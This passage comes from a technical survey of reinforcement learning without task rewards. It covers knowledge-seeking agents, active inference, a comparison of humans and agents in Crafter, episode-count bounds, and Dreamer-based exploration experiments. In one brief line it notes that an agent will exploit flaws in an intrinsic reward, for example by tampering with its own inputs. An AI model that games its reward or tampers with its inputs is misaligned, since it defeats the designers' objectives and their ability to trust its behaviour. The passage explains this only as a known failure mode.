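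The first version seeks entropy. It scores each percept by $-\log \xi(e)$, so less probable percepts score higher. This works well in a deterministic world, where each hypothesis predicts one percept with certainty. The noise term in the equation above is then zero, and all the agent's uncertainty comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true. It fails in a noisy world, because the agent scores one bit at every step for watching the coin screen, forever.

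The information-seeking version values only reductions in its own uncertainty. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) prove in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. It does not treat noise as information, and it avoids inescapable traps, where it would have little left to learn.

Being able to predict the results of untaken actions is an unusually strong property. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that a Bayesian agent with the same kind of prior generally learns only the value of the policy it follows. An agent that can predict the results of every action has the information it needs to plan for a new reward, so this theorem is the closest result in the general theory to Jin and colleagues' guarantee for small environments.

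The guarantee is much weaker in practice, however. It holds only in the limit, with no bound on the number of steps. Some hypotheses are also impossible to rule out with any amount of evidence, such as the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue next Tuesday, so the agent's uncertainty may never reach zero. No computer can run the agent exactly. Leike and Hutter show that near-optimal versions are limit computable, which means a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has settled.

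Aslanides tested small approximations of these agents in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. When a source of random symbols was next to the starting tile, the entropy-seeking agents stayed to watch it and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. A second experiment replaced this source with a dispenser that worked three times in four. When the agents modelled each tile separately, the information-seeking agent visited an average of 98.8 per cent of the reachable tiles within 200 steps over 50 runs, compared with 72.7 per cent for the agent that scores $-\log\xi(e)$.

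The information-seeker did worse when its hypotheses assumed exactly one dispenser and differed only about its location. It visited 77.2 per cent of the tiles on average, with wide variation between runs. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so every action was worth zero and it wandered at random. That is harmless if the hypotheses are right, but if there were a second dispenser, the agent would have no reason to look for it. Information gain measures progress on the questions that a designer has built into the hypotheses, and an agent can answer them all before it has covered its environment.

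Knowledge-seeking can also improve an agent that does have a reward. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, pursues reward until the information it expects to gain by exploring exceeds a threshold, then explores for a while before returning to reward. With a suitable discount function, its average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero in every computable environment, including noisy ones. Aslanides warns against reading too much into such results, because an agent in a trap where all policies are equally bad also has no shortfall from that point on.

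### Expected free energy and prior preferences

Active inference, a theory of perception and behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, puts the search for information and the pursuit of goals into one formula. The agent compares policies by their expected free energy and favours those with low values:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)\big)\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(o)\big]}_{\text{fit with prior preferences}}.$$

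$Q$ stands for the agent's beliefs about the hidden state $s$ before and after an observation $o$. The prior preferences $P(o)$ assign high probability to the observations the agent is supposed to bring about.

Suppose the robot's preferences assign probability 0.9 to a charged battery and 0.1 to an empty one. The difference between their logarithms is 3.2 bits, so the robot would accept an empty battery only if doing so let it open at least four sealed boxes. If $P$ is the same for every observation, the second term is the same for every policy, and the agent seeks only information.

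Even then, whether the agent gets stuck at the screen depends on how its model describes the flips. If the model treats them as noise in the observation, they carry no information about the hidden state. If it treats the face of the coin as a hidden state that the screen reveals, every flip gives the agent a full bit of information, however many it has seen. Some versions of the theory add a term for information about the model's parameters, such as the coin's odds. That term fades, but adding it does not remove the bit about the hidden state that each flip gives in the second case.

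Prior preferences are arguably a reward under another name. Any reward $r(o)$ can be converted into a preference distribution $P(o)$ proportional to $2^{r(o)}$. The expected value of $\log_2 P(o)$ is then the expected reward minus a constant, so the preference term ranks policies exactly as the reward would.

Defenders of the distinction can reply that a reward comes from outside the agent, whereas preferences are part of the agent's own model and may come from its history, much as an animal's body is set up for a certain temperature. They can add that the formula measures preferences and information in the same unit, while a designer who adds a curiosity bonus to an ordinary reward has to choose the bonus's weight.

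The reply about origins seems right, but it doesn't change the algebra, since a reward has the same effect wherever it comes from. The reply about units is weaker. Doubling $r(o)$ before converting it into preferences doubles its importance relative to information, so the designer has still chosen a weight. Whether learning is reward-free depends on whether the preferences encode the task. A robot with flat preferences learns without a task reward. A robot whose preferences favour a clean counter is reward-aware, and one whose preferences favour only a charged battery has a goal, but not the one its owner will later give it.

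### Whether an intrinsic reward is still a reward

An agent that maximises novelty is maximising a number, so it is fair to ask in what sense it learns without rewards. The same question applies to every other objective in this section.

Much of the algorithm is the same with or without rewards. Aslanides defines a utility agent as a reinforcement learner in which a function of the agent's history replaces the reward, and builds the knowledge-seeking agents by changing that function and keeping the same planner. Some of the agents differ by a single line of code. Keller and colleagues likewise train exploration and task behaviour with the same kind of algorithm and change only the score.

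Someone who knows the task has to specify a task reward, and the environment or a person has to deliver it. A designer can write the formula for an intrinsic reward before anyone has chosen a task, and the agent computes the reward from its own experience, so it can start learning without a task. Because the reward depends on that experience, the same event can produce a large reward the first time and none the tenth.

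An agent with an intrinsic reward is still an optimiser. It will exploit flaws in that reward as readily as flaws in a task reward, by watching static or, if it can, by tampering with its own inputs. The designer still influences the agent through the hypotheses, the description of the state and the choice of objective. A researcher who tries many intrinsic rewards and keeps the one that works best on a set of tasks has let some information about those tasks into the exploration phase, even though no agent ever received a task reward.

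### Children, adults and agents in the game Crafter

People also explore without instructions. Lidayan and colleagues compared 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 with artificial agents in Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some steps depend on others. For example, players need a pickaxe to mine coal, and they need wood to make the pickaxe. None of the participants had seen the game before. They watched a video about the controller, but they were not told of any objective and saw no score. They could play for up to 20 minutes. Adults took over 2,700 actions on average, and children over 1,300.

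The researchers trained 13 agents with each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent. The APT agents received the entropy-based reward. The NovelD agents received a reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory, as a stand-in for information gain. A comparison group received a task reward for reaching the game's milestones, and another group acted at random. All the agents saw labels such as "tree" instead of raw pixels, to give them some of the knowledge people already have.

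Adults explored further than the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five measures of milestones reached and share of the map visited. NovelD did about as well as the children, except that it visited less of the map. Agents with the task reward matched the adults on the average share of milestones reached per life, the measure closest to what the agents had trained on. Random agents came last on almost every measure, so the intrinsic rewards did help.

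APT's result shows the noise problem in a realistic setting. APT was rewarded for entropy but ended with less of it than the other trained agents. The researchers calculated entropy from a compact description of the state, which covered what the player is facing, what it carries, and any improvement in its health or supplies. APT used the full view, where the arrangement of distant trees also counts as variety. Much of its exploration probably went toward differences that don't affect what a player can do.

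Entropy and empowerment rose with the number of milestones reached among both adults and children, but information gain did so only among adults. Lidayan and colleagues measured information gain by how rarely a player had tried an action in a given state, whether or not the action had any effect, so a child could score highly by trying many things that don't work. The link between information gain and milestones is less settled than the other two, since the study's 2025 preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, found no consistent correlation. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that an agent might benefit from seeking variety early and control later.

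These correlations are weak evidence about what moves people to explore. A player who makes more tools passes through more distinct states and gains more options, whatever the motive, so high entropy and empowerment could be by-products of playing well. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives the idea some independent support, because it found that children and adults are sensitive to how far they can control an outcome when they investigate causes. The obvious test in Crafter would be to train an agent to maximise empowerment, but Lidayan and colleagues did not do this because calculating empowerment takes too much computation at that scale.

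Prior knowledge is the other likely reason for the adults' lead. According to the preprint, agents needed over 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance. But adults already know that trees provide wood and skeletons are dangerous, while an agent that starts from nothing has to discover this. Most of the adults had also played Minecraft, although this made little difference to their results. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the adults' lead came from better motives and how much from better knowledge.

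People may also explore by setting themselves goals. The researchers transcribed what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who voiced more goals, such as "I need meat!", also reached more milestones per life (a correlation of 0.8). This result is preliminary because the sample was small and the analysis was not planned in advance. Keener players may also simply talk more about their plans.

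An agent with extensive prior knowledge can apparently explore without any formula for novelty. In *Is this machine playing?*, Isola and colleagues (2026) put an AI coding assistant in control of a body on an unfamiliar virtual island, with a minimal instruction that mentioned no task or reward. In runs of thirty hours, thirteen such agents climbed hills, built towers, tested the island's physics and learned techniques that later let them do more. The same activities kept recurring, though each agent's history was different. Nobody had to define an intrinsic reward for the island, but the assistant already had extensive knowledge from its training, including a good deal about what people find worth doing.

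## What it costs to explore before the goal is known

A curious agent usually cannot tell when it has explored enough to handle any goal. For environments with a limited number of states, theorists have worked out how many episodes are enough in the worst case, and how many fewer an agent would need if it knew its reward from the start. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues illustrates how an agent uses these episodes.

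### The algorithm of Jin and colleagues

The agent first learns how to reach every state. For each state $s$ and step $h$, it uses the self-made reward described earlier, under which a policy's value is the probability of being in $s$ at step $h$. The agent runs EULER, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, on this reward for a fixed number of episodes and keeps every policy that EULER tried. It then changes each policy to pick a random action on arriving in $s$ at step $h$, so that the data will include all the actions available there. With 100 states and 10 steps per episode, the agent runs EULER on 1,000 different rewards.

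The agent then collects its data. It draws a policy at random from the whole pool, runs it for one episode, records what happens, and repeats. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability that this mixture of policies is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Jin and colleagues prove that for every state the agent needs to care about,

$$\max_\pi \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH,$$

where $S$ and $A$ now stand for the numbers of states and actions. Whatever policy turns out to be best for a later reward, it visits no such state and action more than $2SAH$ times as often as the mixture does. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that limit is 8,000. This may sound weak, but the mixture has to share its episodes among 4,000 combinations of state, action and step.

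The agent estimates the dynamics by counting outcomes. If it pushed a door 500 times at step 1 and the door opened 390 times, the estimated probability of opening is 0.78. Once the reward is specified, a planner can use these estimates in the Bellman equation, working backwards from the last step.

With enough data, the estimated model gives every policy a value within $\epsilon$ of its true value, whatever the reward. The policy that is best in the model is then at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the optimal policy, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy's value and underestimate the optimal policy's value by up to $\epsilon$ each. An approximate planner adds its own error.

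### Which states the agent can ignore

No amount of skill gets an agent to some states more than very rarely, so it cannot collect much data there. Jin and colleagues call a state $\delta$-significant at step $h$ if at least one policy reaches it at that step with probability $\delta$ or more. They set the cut-off at

$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{2SH^2}.$$

There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step. Any policy reaches each insignificant combination with probability below $\delta$ and can earn at most $H$ afterwards. Together, the insignificant combinations therefore contribute less than $SH \times \delta \times H = \epsilon/2$ to the policy's value.

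For 100 states, 10 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the cut-off is five in a million. The once-in-a-million cupboard mentioned earlier falls below it, and its contents could add at most 0.00001 to the expected total. This argument depends on rewards staying between 0 and 1. If opening the cupboard could burn the flat down, and the owner counted that as losing a million points, the agent could not safely ignore it.

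States just above the cut-off are difficult to explore. To collect data from a state that the best policy reaches five times in a million, the agent needs a policy that reaches it about as often, and finding one requires detecting very small differences in probability. Jin and colleagues chose EULER because its error shrinks when the best achievable value is small. The number of episodes it needs for such a state grows with $1/\delta$, which is 200,000 here. Under a cruder guarantee, the number would grow with $1/\delta^2$, which is 40 billion.

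### How many episodes exploration takes

The leading term in Jin and colleagues' bound is $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, and later algorithms reduced the power of $H$. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) replaced the separate learning problems with a single upper limit on how wrong the agent's value estimates could be for any policy and any reward. The agent explores where this limit is highest and stops once the limit at the start of the episode falls below $\epsilon/2$, which takes about $H^4S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ with an exploration bonus that shrinks as $1/n$ after $n$ visits, instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ridel and Cohen have since proved that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case,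 except by constant or logarithmic factors.

An agent that knows its one reward from the start needs fewer episodes. Ménard and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that takes about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes when $\epsilon$ is small enough. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) reach the same rate in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* without showing the agent any reward, provided the later reward comes from a limited list. They point out that earlier lower bounds rule out a faster rate, even for a single known reward.

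| Setting | Episodes needed | With $S=100$, $A=4$, $H=10$, $\epsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, known from the start | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ | $4\times10^7$ |
| Reward-agnostic: a limited list of rewards, fixed in advance | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ | $4\times10^7$ |
| Reward-free: any reward at all | $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | $4\times10^9$ |

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as $\epsilon$ shrinks. It covers the case where the dynamics can change from one step of the episode to the next. If the dynamics are the same at every step, the known lower bound for reward-free exploration is smaller by a factor of $H$.

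These formulas can be read as the number of unknowns multiplied by the square of the precision required. The environment in the example has $S^2AH = 400{,}000$ transition probabilities. The total reward can be as high as 10, so an error of 0.1 is one part in a hundred, and the square of a hundred is 10,000. Multiplying 400,000 by 10,000 gives 4 billion. With one known reward, the agent needs only the average value of what follows each of the $SAH = 4{,}000$ combinations of state, action and step, and multiplying 4,000 by 10,000 gives 40 million. Halving $\epsilon$ quadruples both figures.

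Papers don't all measure reward on the same scale. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives Ménard and colleagues' rate with $H$ where the table has $H^3$. Both rates describe the same amount of exploration, because the paper limits an episode's total reward to 1, so an error of 0.1 out of 10 becomes 0.01 out of 1.

A robot that completed one episode a minute would need about 76 years for 40 million episodes and 7,600 years for 4 billion. These figures are orders of magnitude for the hardest environment of a given size, not predictions, and an agent in an ordinary flat would learn far faster. The ratio between them is more informative, since it measures how much more experience an agent needs when it must prepare for any reward.

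### Where the extra factor of S comes from

Suppose an action leads to each of 100 rooms with probability 0.01, and the agent tries it 10,000 times. It should see each room about 100 times, but a typical count will be off by about 10. If the owner decided beforehand which 50 rooms earn a point, the overcounts and undercounts mostly cancel, so the agent's estimate of the action's value will usually be within about 0.005 of the true value, 0.5.

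If the owner instead looks at the data first and awards a point only for the rooms that came up more often than expected, the errors no longer cancel. About 50 rooms exceed their expected count by an average of 8, which makes 400 extra visits in 10,000, so the agent estimates the action's value at 0.54. It would wrongly prefer that action to one that reliably earns 0.52. Bringing the error back down to 0.005 takes about 64 times as many tries, and this factor grows in proportion to the number of rooms.

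Real owners are unlikely to choose rewards this way, but the reward-free guarantee must hold for every reward function at once, including this one.

The same calculation suggests that the penalty depends on how many places an action can lead to. If pushing a door can only leave the robot in the hall or take it to the kitchen, errors have little room to add up, and the extra factor should be closer to 2 than to 100. In the environment that Jin and colleagues use to prove their lower bound, by contrast, an action can lead to many places. The agent travels down a branching tree to one of many junctions, where every action can lead to any of many end states with nearly equal but unknown probabilities. Depending on the reward, the agent may have to go to any junction, and its success there may depend on any pattern of end states, so it has to learn all the probabilities at all the junctions. Ridel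 and Cohen make this environment harder by letting the agent wait at the start while the probabilities change from step to step. The right time to leave can then also depend on the reward, which multiplies the number of things to learn by $H$.

### When the list of possible rewards is limited

Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that preparing for $N$ tasks can take far fewer than $N$ times as many episodes as preparing for one. They took a standard algorithm for learning from a reward and set the reward to zero, leaving only a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. The agent then goes wherever it expects to collect the most bonuses. The number of episodes it needs grows with $\log N$, and the natural logarithm is 4.6 for 100 tasks and 6.9 for 1,000.

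For a single task, the reward-free version has the same guarantee as the original algorithm, to leading order. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pursuing the reward during learning may not speed learning up at all, and may be necessary only when the agent has to perform well while it learns. In a typical environment, though, an agent that sees rewards may still learn faster, because it can use them to avoid large areas that don't matter.

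The logarithm also explains the factor of $S$ in the reward-free rate. If each of 100 rooms may or may not earn a point, there are $2^{100}$ possible rewards, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 69. Preparing for every reward is like preparing for a list whose length grows exponentially with the number of states, so the logarithm of that length grows in proportion to $S$. Zhang and colleagues note that Jin and colleagues' lower bound requires exponentially many rewards.

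Li and colleagues' algorithm explores in the same way for a short list of possible rewards as for arbitrary rewards, and only the number of episodes differs. It first estimates which occupancies different policies can achieve, then picks the mixture of policies with the highest sum of logarithms of occupancy. This score falls steeply if there is a reachable place that the mixture rarely visits. Once it is given a reward, the algorithm plans cautiously by lowering its value estimates for actions with little data.

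The agent therefore doesn't need to see the list while it explores. The guarantee requires only that the list is not too long and that nobody drew it up by looking at the data. Not knowing the goal thus adds fairly little to the amount of data needed in the worst case. Most of the extra factor of $S$ comes from protecting against goals for which the errors in the agent's model happen to be especially harmful. Strictly speaking, the guarantee doesn't cover an engineer who repeatedly revises a reward after seeing the policies learned from the same data. But the engineer is trying to improve the robot's behaviour, not looking for estimation errors, so the damage is probably much smaller than the worst case.

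At moderate accuracy, the proven saving is smaller than it appears in the table. Li and colleagues' full bound has a second term, $H^6S^4A^4/\epsilon$, which comes to about $2.6\times10^{17}$ episodes in the example. Ridel and Cohen reduce this term to $H^4S^2A/\epsilon$, which is still 4 billion episodes, as many as reward-free exploration takes. Their second term is larger than their first until $\epsilon$ falls below about $1/(SH)$, which is 0.001 here. At that accuracy, their two terms add up to 800 billion episodes, compared with 40 trillion for reward-free exploration. Nobody has shown that the second term is unavoidable, and Ridel and Cohen describe the remaining gap at low accuracy as open.

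The amount of data needed also depends on how the agent receives the reward. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the agent gets only noisy samples of the reward at the steps it recorded, instead of a complete reward function. Each new task therefore adds thousands of unknown reward values, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed amount of data is enough for an unlimited number of tasks.

### How many goals make it worthwhile

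An agent that starts from scratch with each new goal needs 40 million episodes per goal in the example. Reward-free exploration takes 4 billion episodes once. The two come out equal at 100 goals. More generally, they break even when the number of goals equals the number of states, because $H$, $A$ and $\epsilon$ cancel:

$$N \cdot \frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2} = \frac{H^3S^2A}{\epsilon^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N = S.$$

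The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, which could move this point considerably in either direction. An agent that learns from rewards could also keep the data from its earlier goals instead of starting from scratch each time. It would then need fewer new episodes for each goal, so reward-free exploration would need more than 100 goals before it used fewer episodes in total. How much the old data helps depends on the goals, since an agent that has spent its time on the kitchen counter may know nothing about the balcony.

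Exploring first becomes worthwhile with far fewer goals if they can be listed in advance. For a modest list, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm needs about as many episodes as its reward-aware counterpart needs for one goal, so a single round of exploration can take fewer episodes overall once there are two goals. The figure of 100 applies only when the guarantee must cover every conceivable reward.

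A robot's state includes everything that affects what happens next, not only which room it is in. In a five-room flat with 20 objects that can each be in one of two places, the objects alone have about a million possible arrangements. Under a guarantee that treats each arrangement as a separate state, reward-free exploration breaks even at about a million chores rather than five, and the number of episodes required is impractically large with or without a reward. To say anything about such environments, theorists have to assume that different states have something in common.

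### Environments with more structure

In a linear Markov decision process, $d$ known numbers, called features, describe each state and action. The transition probabilities and rewards are weighted sums of these features, with unknown weights:

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu_h(s') \rangle, \qquad r_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h \rangle.$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of features, $\mu_h(s')$ and $\theta_h$ are lists of weights, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a simple case, the environment can respond in $d$ basic ways, and each action in each state produces a known blend of them. What the agent learns in one state then helps it predict what happens in others, even if there are infinitely many states.

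Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gave an algorithm that explores such an environment without rewards in about $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes, regardless of the number of states. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, reduced this to $d^2H^5/\epsilon^2$. They also proved that an agent with a known reward needs at least $d^2H^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case, so the penalty for not knowing the reward no longer grows with the size of the environment's description. The title slightly overstates the result, because the two bounds still differ by a factor of $H^3$, or 1,000 for an episode of ten steps. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect better analysis to close this gap.

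The algorithm treats hard-to-reach states more gradually. It sorts the features into groups, each about half as easy to reach as the one before, and accepts twice the error in each successive group, since errors in places the agent seldom visits do little harm. Doubling the allowed error cuts the number of samples needed to a quarter, but each sample takes twice as many episodes to collect. Each group therefore needs about half as many episodes as the previous one, which keeps the total manageable.

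The penalty disappears because the reward-aware agent needs more data, not because exploring without a reward needs little. In the environment behind the lower bound, the agent chooses from a continuous range of actions and each feature contributes a little to success, so even an agent with only one goal has to learn about all $d$ features. A finite environment is the special case $d = SA$, where the linear rate grows with $S^2A^2$, worse than both finite rates in the table. An agent in a small finite environment would do better with algorithms designed for it, and for those the penalty of a factor of $S$ remains.

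A slightly weaker assumption can make reward-free exploration hopeless. Wang and colleagues also consider environments in which only the optimal values are weighted sums of the features, while the transition probabilities can be anything. In one of these environments, the agent turns left or right at every step, and exactly one of $2^{H-2}$ routes leads to a special state, where one of two actions leads to the reward. An agent exploring without a reward has no information about which route is right. With $H = 50$ steps there are about 280 trillion routes, so it will almost certainly never find the special state.

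Even if the reward reveals the route when it arrives, the agent has no data on the two actions at the end and can no longer try them, so it can only guess. A single extra episode would show which one is right. In deterministic environments like this one, an agent that sees rewards while it explores can use the features to narrow down the right route, and the number of episodes it needs grows only polynomially. Features that are good enough for predicting values can be useless for exploring without a reward, because they may contain no information about the dynamics.

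Wang and colleagues established this exponential gap only for deterministic environments. In 2020, they described it as an open problem whether a reward-aware agent can avoid needing exponentially many samples when outcomes are random. They also found that, in the deterministic case, reward-free learning takes only a polynomial number of samples if the agent has a simulator, which lets it query the result of any action in any state without first reaching that state.

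## Experiments on world models learned without task rewards

The episode counts in the last section apply to environments with a limited number of states or with known features. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a robot that sees through a camera, so researchers rely on experiments. They let an agent explore without a task reward, give it a task, and compare it with an agent that had the reward from the start. These comparisons are often unfair because the two agents had different amounts of experience.

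### How a Dreamer agent practises inside its own model

Many of these experiments use Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed. A Dreamer agent learns a world model from recorded experience, then trains its policy inside the model instead of in the real environment. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, most of which don't matter, so the model works with a compact description called the latent state. One part, $h_t$, is a memory of what has happened so far. The other, $z_t$, describes whatever the memory alone does not settle about the present moment:

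$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim \begin{cases} q(z \mid h_t, x_t) & \text{if the agent has the image } x_t, \\ p(z \mid h_t) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the household robot has just pushed the kitchen door. Before the next image arrives, $p$ predicts from memory whether the door opened. Once the image arrives, $q$ uses it to determine whether the door did open. Training moves the prediction from $p$ towards the result from $q$, so after many pushes $p$ should give the open door a probability of about 0.8. Prediction would be trivial if the latent state contained no information, so training also requires a decoder to rebuild the image from the latent state.

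Once it has learned $p$, the agent can continue without images. It starts from a recorded moment, lets the policy choose an action, updates the memory, draws $z$ from $p$, and repeats. Keller and colleagues use imagined sequences of 15 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the value $v$ of each latent state, and the policy learns to choose actions that lead to a high return:

$$R_t = r_{t+1} + d_{t+1}\big[(1-\lambda)\, v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}\big].$$

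Here $s$ combines $h$ and $z$, and $d$ is the predicted probability that the episode continues, multiplied by a discount factor. $\lambda$, set to 0.95, controls how much the return relies on imagined rewards rather than the critic's estimates. At the end of the sequence, the critic estimates the rewards that would follow. Prediction errors have little time to compound over such short sequences, but the agent depends on the critic to account for any rewards that come later.

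In 2020 Ramanan Sekar and colleagues made a reward-free version called Plan2Explore. During exploration, they replaced the task reward in the imagined sequences with the disagreement among several models that predict the next state. The agent can therefore search in imagination for places where its models would disagree and then go to them, whereas many curious agents discover that a place is new only when they get there. When someone supplies a task, the agent learns to predict the task reward from its recordings and trains a second policy on those predictions in imagination. This is called zero-shot control if the policy works without further steps in the environment, and few-shot adaptation if the agent needs some practice.

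### Twenty-four intrinsic rewards compared

Keller and colleagues published the broadest test of this approach in November 2026. They tried 24 intrinsic rewards in the same Dreamer agent. Nine were based on prediction, four on the spread of visited states, and eleven on empowerment or distinguishable skills. They also compared three ways of tying the latent state to the observation. DreamerV3 reconstructs the image, NE-Dreamer predicts an encoder's summary of the next image, and R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to the encoder's summary of the current image.

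The first test covered 25 control tasks, in which an agent moves a simulated body using measurements such as the angles of its joints. After a million steps of exploration, many of the methods matched an agent trained on the task reward, apparently for the same number of steps. This is a strong result because the exploring agents practised the tasks only inside their learned world models.

Results were much weaker in Craftax, a faster version of the game Crafter, where the agents saw only images and explored for five million steps. The best method reached 51 per cent of the task-trained agent's score. Plain prediction error did well, but many of the state-entropy, empowerment and skill-discovery methods that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks gave no benefit. Keller and colleagues suspect that empowerment and skill-discovery methods struggle with images because they have to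 estimate mutual information from so many numbers. They don't state how much experience the task-trained agent had in Craftax, so the agents compared may have had different amounts.

When the agents controlled a simulated walker from camera images, exploration prepared them about as well as training on the task did, so images alone do not explain the gap. Craftax differs from the walker task in that progress depends on doing things in the right order. The experiment's design probably adds to the difficulty, because the agent learns to predict the task reward from its own recordings. If it never made a stone pickaxe while exploring, it has no example showing that this earns a reward.

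Keller and colleagues conclude that prediction-based curiosity is the strongest family overall, especially with image reconstruction. However, their summary compares only the four best methods in each family, which excludes the five weakest curiosity methods and the seven weakest empowerment and skills methods, but no state-entropy methods. The state-entropy method Proto-RL also had a slightly larger average gain in the adaptation tests than the best curiosity method they report there, at 25.8 against 23.8 per cent of the task-trained score.

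More complex formulas did not reliably help either. In the same tests, simple disagreement gained 19.8 per cent, while CIG, a more complex estimate of information gain, gained only 10.7 per cent. Plain prediction error gained 17.7 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which measures the error in specially learned features. Since the methods also differ in their settings, the gaps don't measure the effect of complexity alone.

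### From one task to another

A world model learned while training on one task might be poor preparation for the next. To test this, Keller and colleagues had the walker explore the standing environment for a million steps without using the task reward, then trained policies for standing, walking and running inside the resulting model. All three tasks have the same body and physics, so they are the same environment to an agent that ignores the task reward. The comparison agent collected its data while learning to stand.

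Curiosity produced the most useful models for walking and running. Empowerment and skill-discovery methods fell far behind when the agents worked from images. The best type of model also depended on the input. R2-Dreamer could transfer well from joint measurements, whereas image reconstruction suited curiosity and state entropy when the agent used a camera.

In a simulated kitchen, exploring without a goal prepared a robot arm for some tasks but not others. Random network distillation (RND) led to a policy that succeeded with the microwave every time. None of the 24 methods could open the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20 per cent of attempts.

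In the adaptation tests, the pretrained agents kept their world models and recordings but started with a new policy. After 500,000 steps of practice on the Craftax task, the best pretrained agent scored 15.8, while an agent starting from scratch scored 5.9. The best agent had been pretrained with Never Give Up (NGU), which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life. Keller and colleagues report that an agent without pretraining needed about 3.11 million steps to reach 15.8, or 6.22 times as many.

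That figure leaves out the five million steps of exploration. With those included, the pretrained agent used 5.5 million steps to learn one task, while the other agent used 3.11 million. If every later task saved as many steps as this one, the pretrained agent would need fewer steps in total from the second task onwards, with 6 million against 6.22 million for two tasks. That margin is small, and Keller and colleagues caution that they did not evaluate the two agents in exactly the same way.

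### When more practice in imagination does harm

Practice inside a world model uses no steps in the real environment, so it would seem sensible to do as much as the computer allows. Keller and colleagues tested this by training task policies for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates in imagination before training them further in the real environment. For the walker, more updates in imagination led to better performance both before and after the real training.

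In Craftax, increasing training from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the policy's immediate score but reduced how much it later gained from real experience. With 500,000 updates, the immediate score no longer improved and later adaptation was much worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model may represent familiar situations accurately but misrepresent the steps needed for further progress. A policy trained longer in such a model sticks more closely to what the model already contains. For example, it might become very good at collecting wood but less likely to try the actions that lead to a stone pickaxe.

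The result for 500,000 updates is not quite comparable with the others. The policies with 5,000 and 50,000 updates were trained from scratch in a finished model, but those with 500,000 had been training since the exploration phase, when the model was still changing. Some of the harm at 500,000 updates could therefore come from behavior learned in an earlier, worse model. The comparison between 5,000 and 50,000 updates doesn't have this problem, and it shows the same trend.

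### Learning to drive before getting a driving task

*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) compared pretraining without task rewards to training on task rewards throughout, with the same total number of steps. Its pretrained agent drove a car in the simulator CARLA, seeing a simplified front view in which colours marked roads, vehicles and other objects. For 500,000 steps in one town, the agent was rewarded only for disagreement among eight predictive models. It then received a task reward for 10,000 steps, either for following its lane or for avoiding collisions, while the world model stayed fixed. The comparison agents used the same Dreamer design and trained on the task reward for all 510,000 steps.

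The table gives the percentage of drives completed without a collision, lane violation or similar failure, averaged over four routes.

| Training | Lane following, home town | Lane following, new town | Collision avoidance, home town | Collision avoidance, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, then task reward | 97.6 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| RND, then task reward | 95.7 | 95.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
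| ICM, then task reward | 81.7 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 85.0 |
| Task reward throughout | 100 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 88.4 |

The agent that had the task reward throughout followed its lane perfectly in the town where it had trained, but scored eleven points lower in the new town. Disagreement and RND both did better than that agent in the new town, while ICM did worse. For collision avoidance, disagreement did best in both towns. One round of exploration could serve both tasks, for a total of 520,000 steps, while training a separate agent on each task's reward took 1.02 million.

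The rule for ending exploration episodes probably favoured the curious agents. An episode ended as soon as the car hit something or crossed a lane marking, which cut off all further curiosity reward. The agents therefore had a reason to learn careful driving without any task reward. Before it received any, the disagreement agent already completed 75.7 per cent of drives in the first town and 73.2 per cent in the second.

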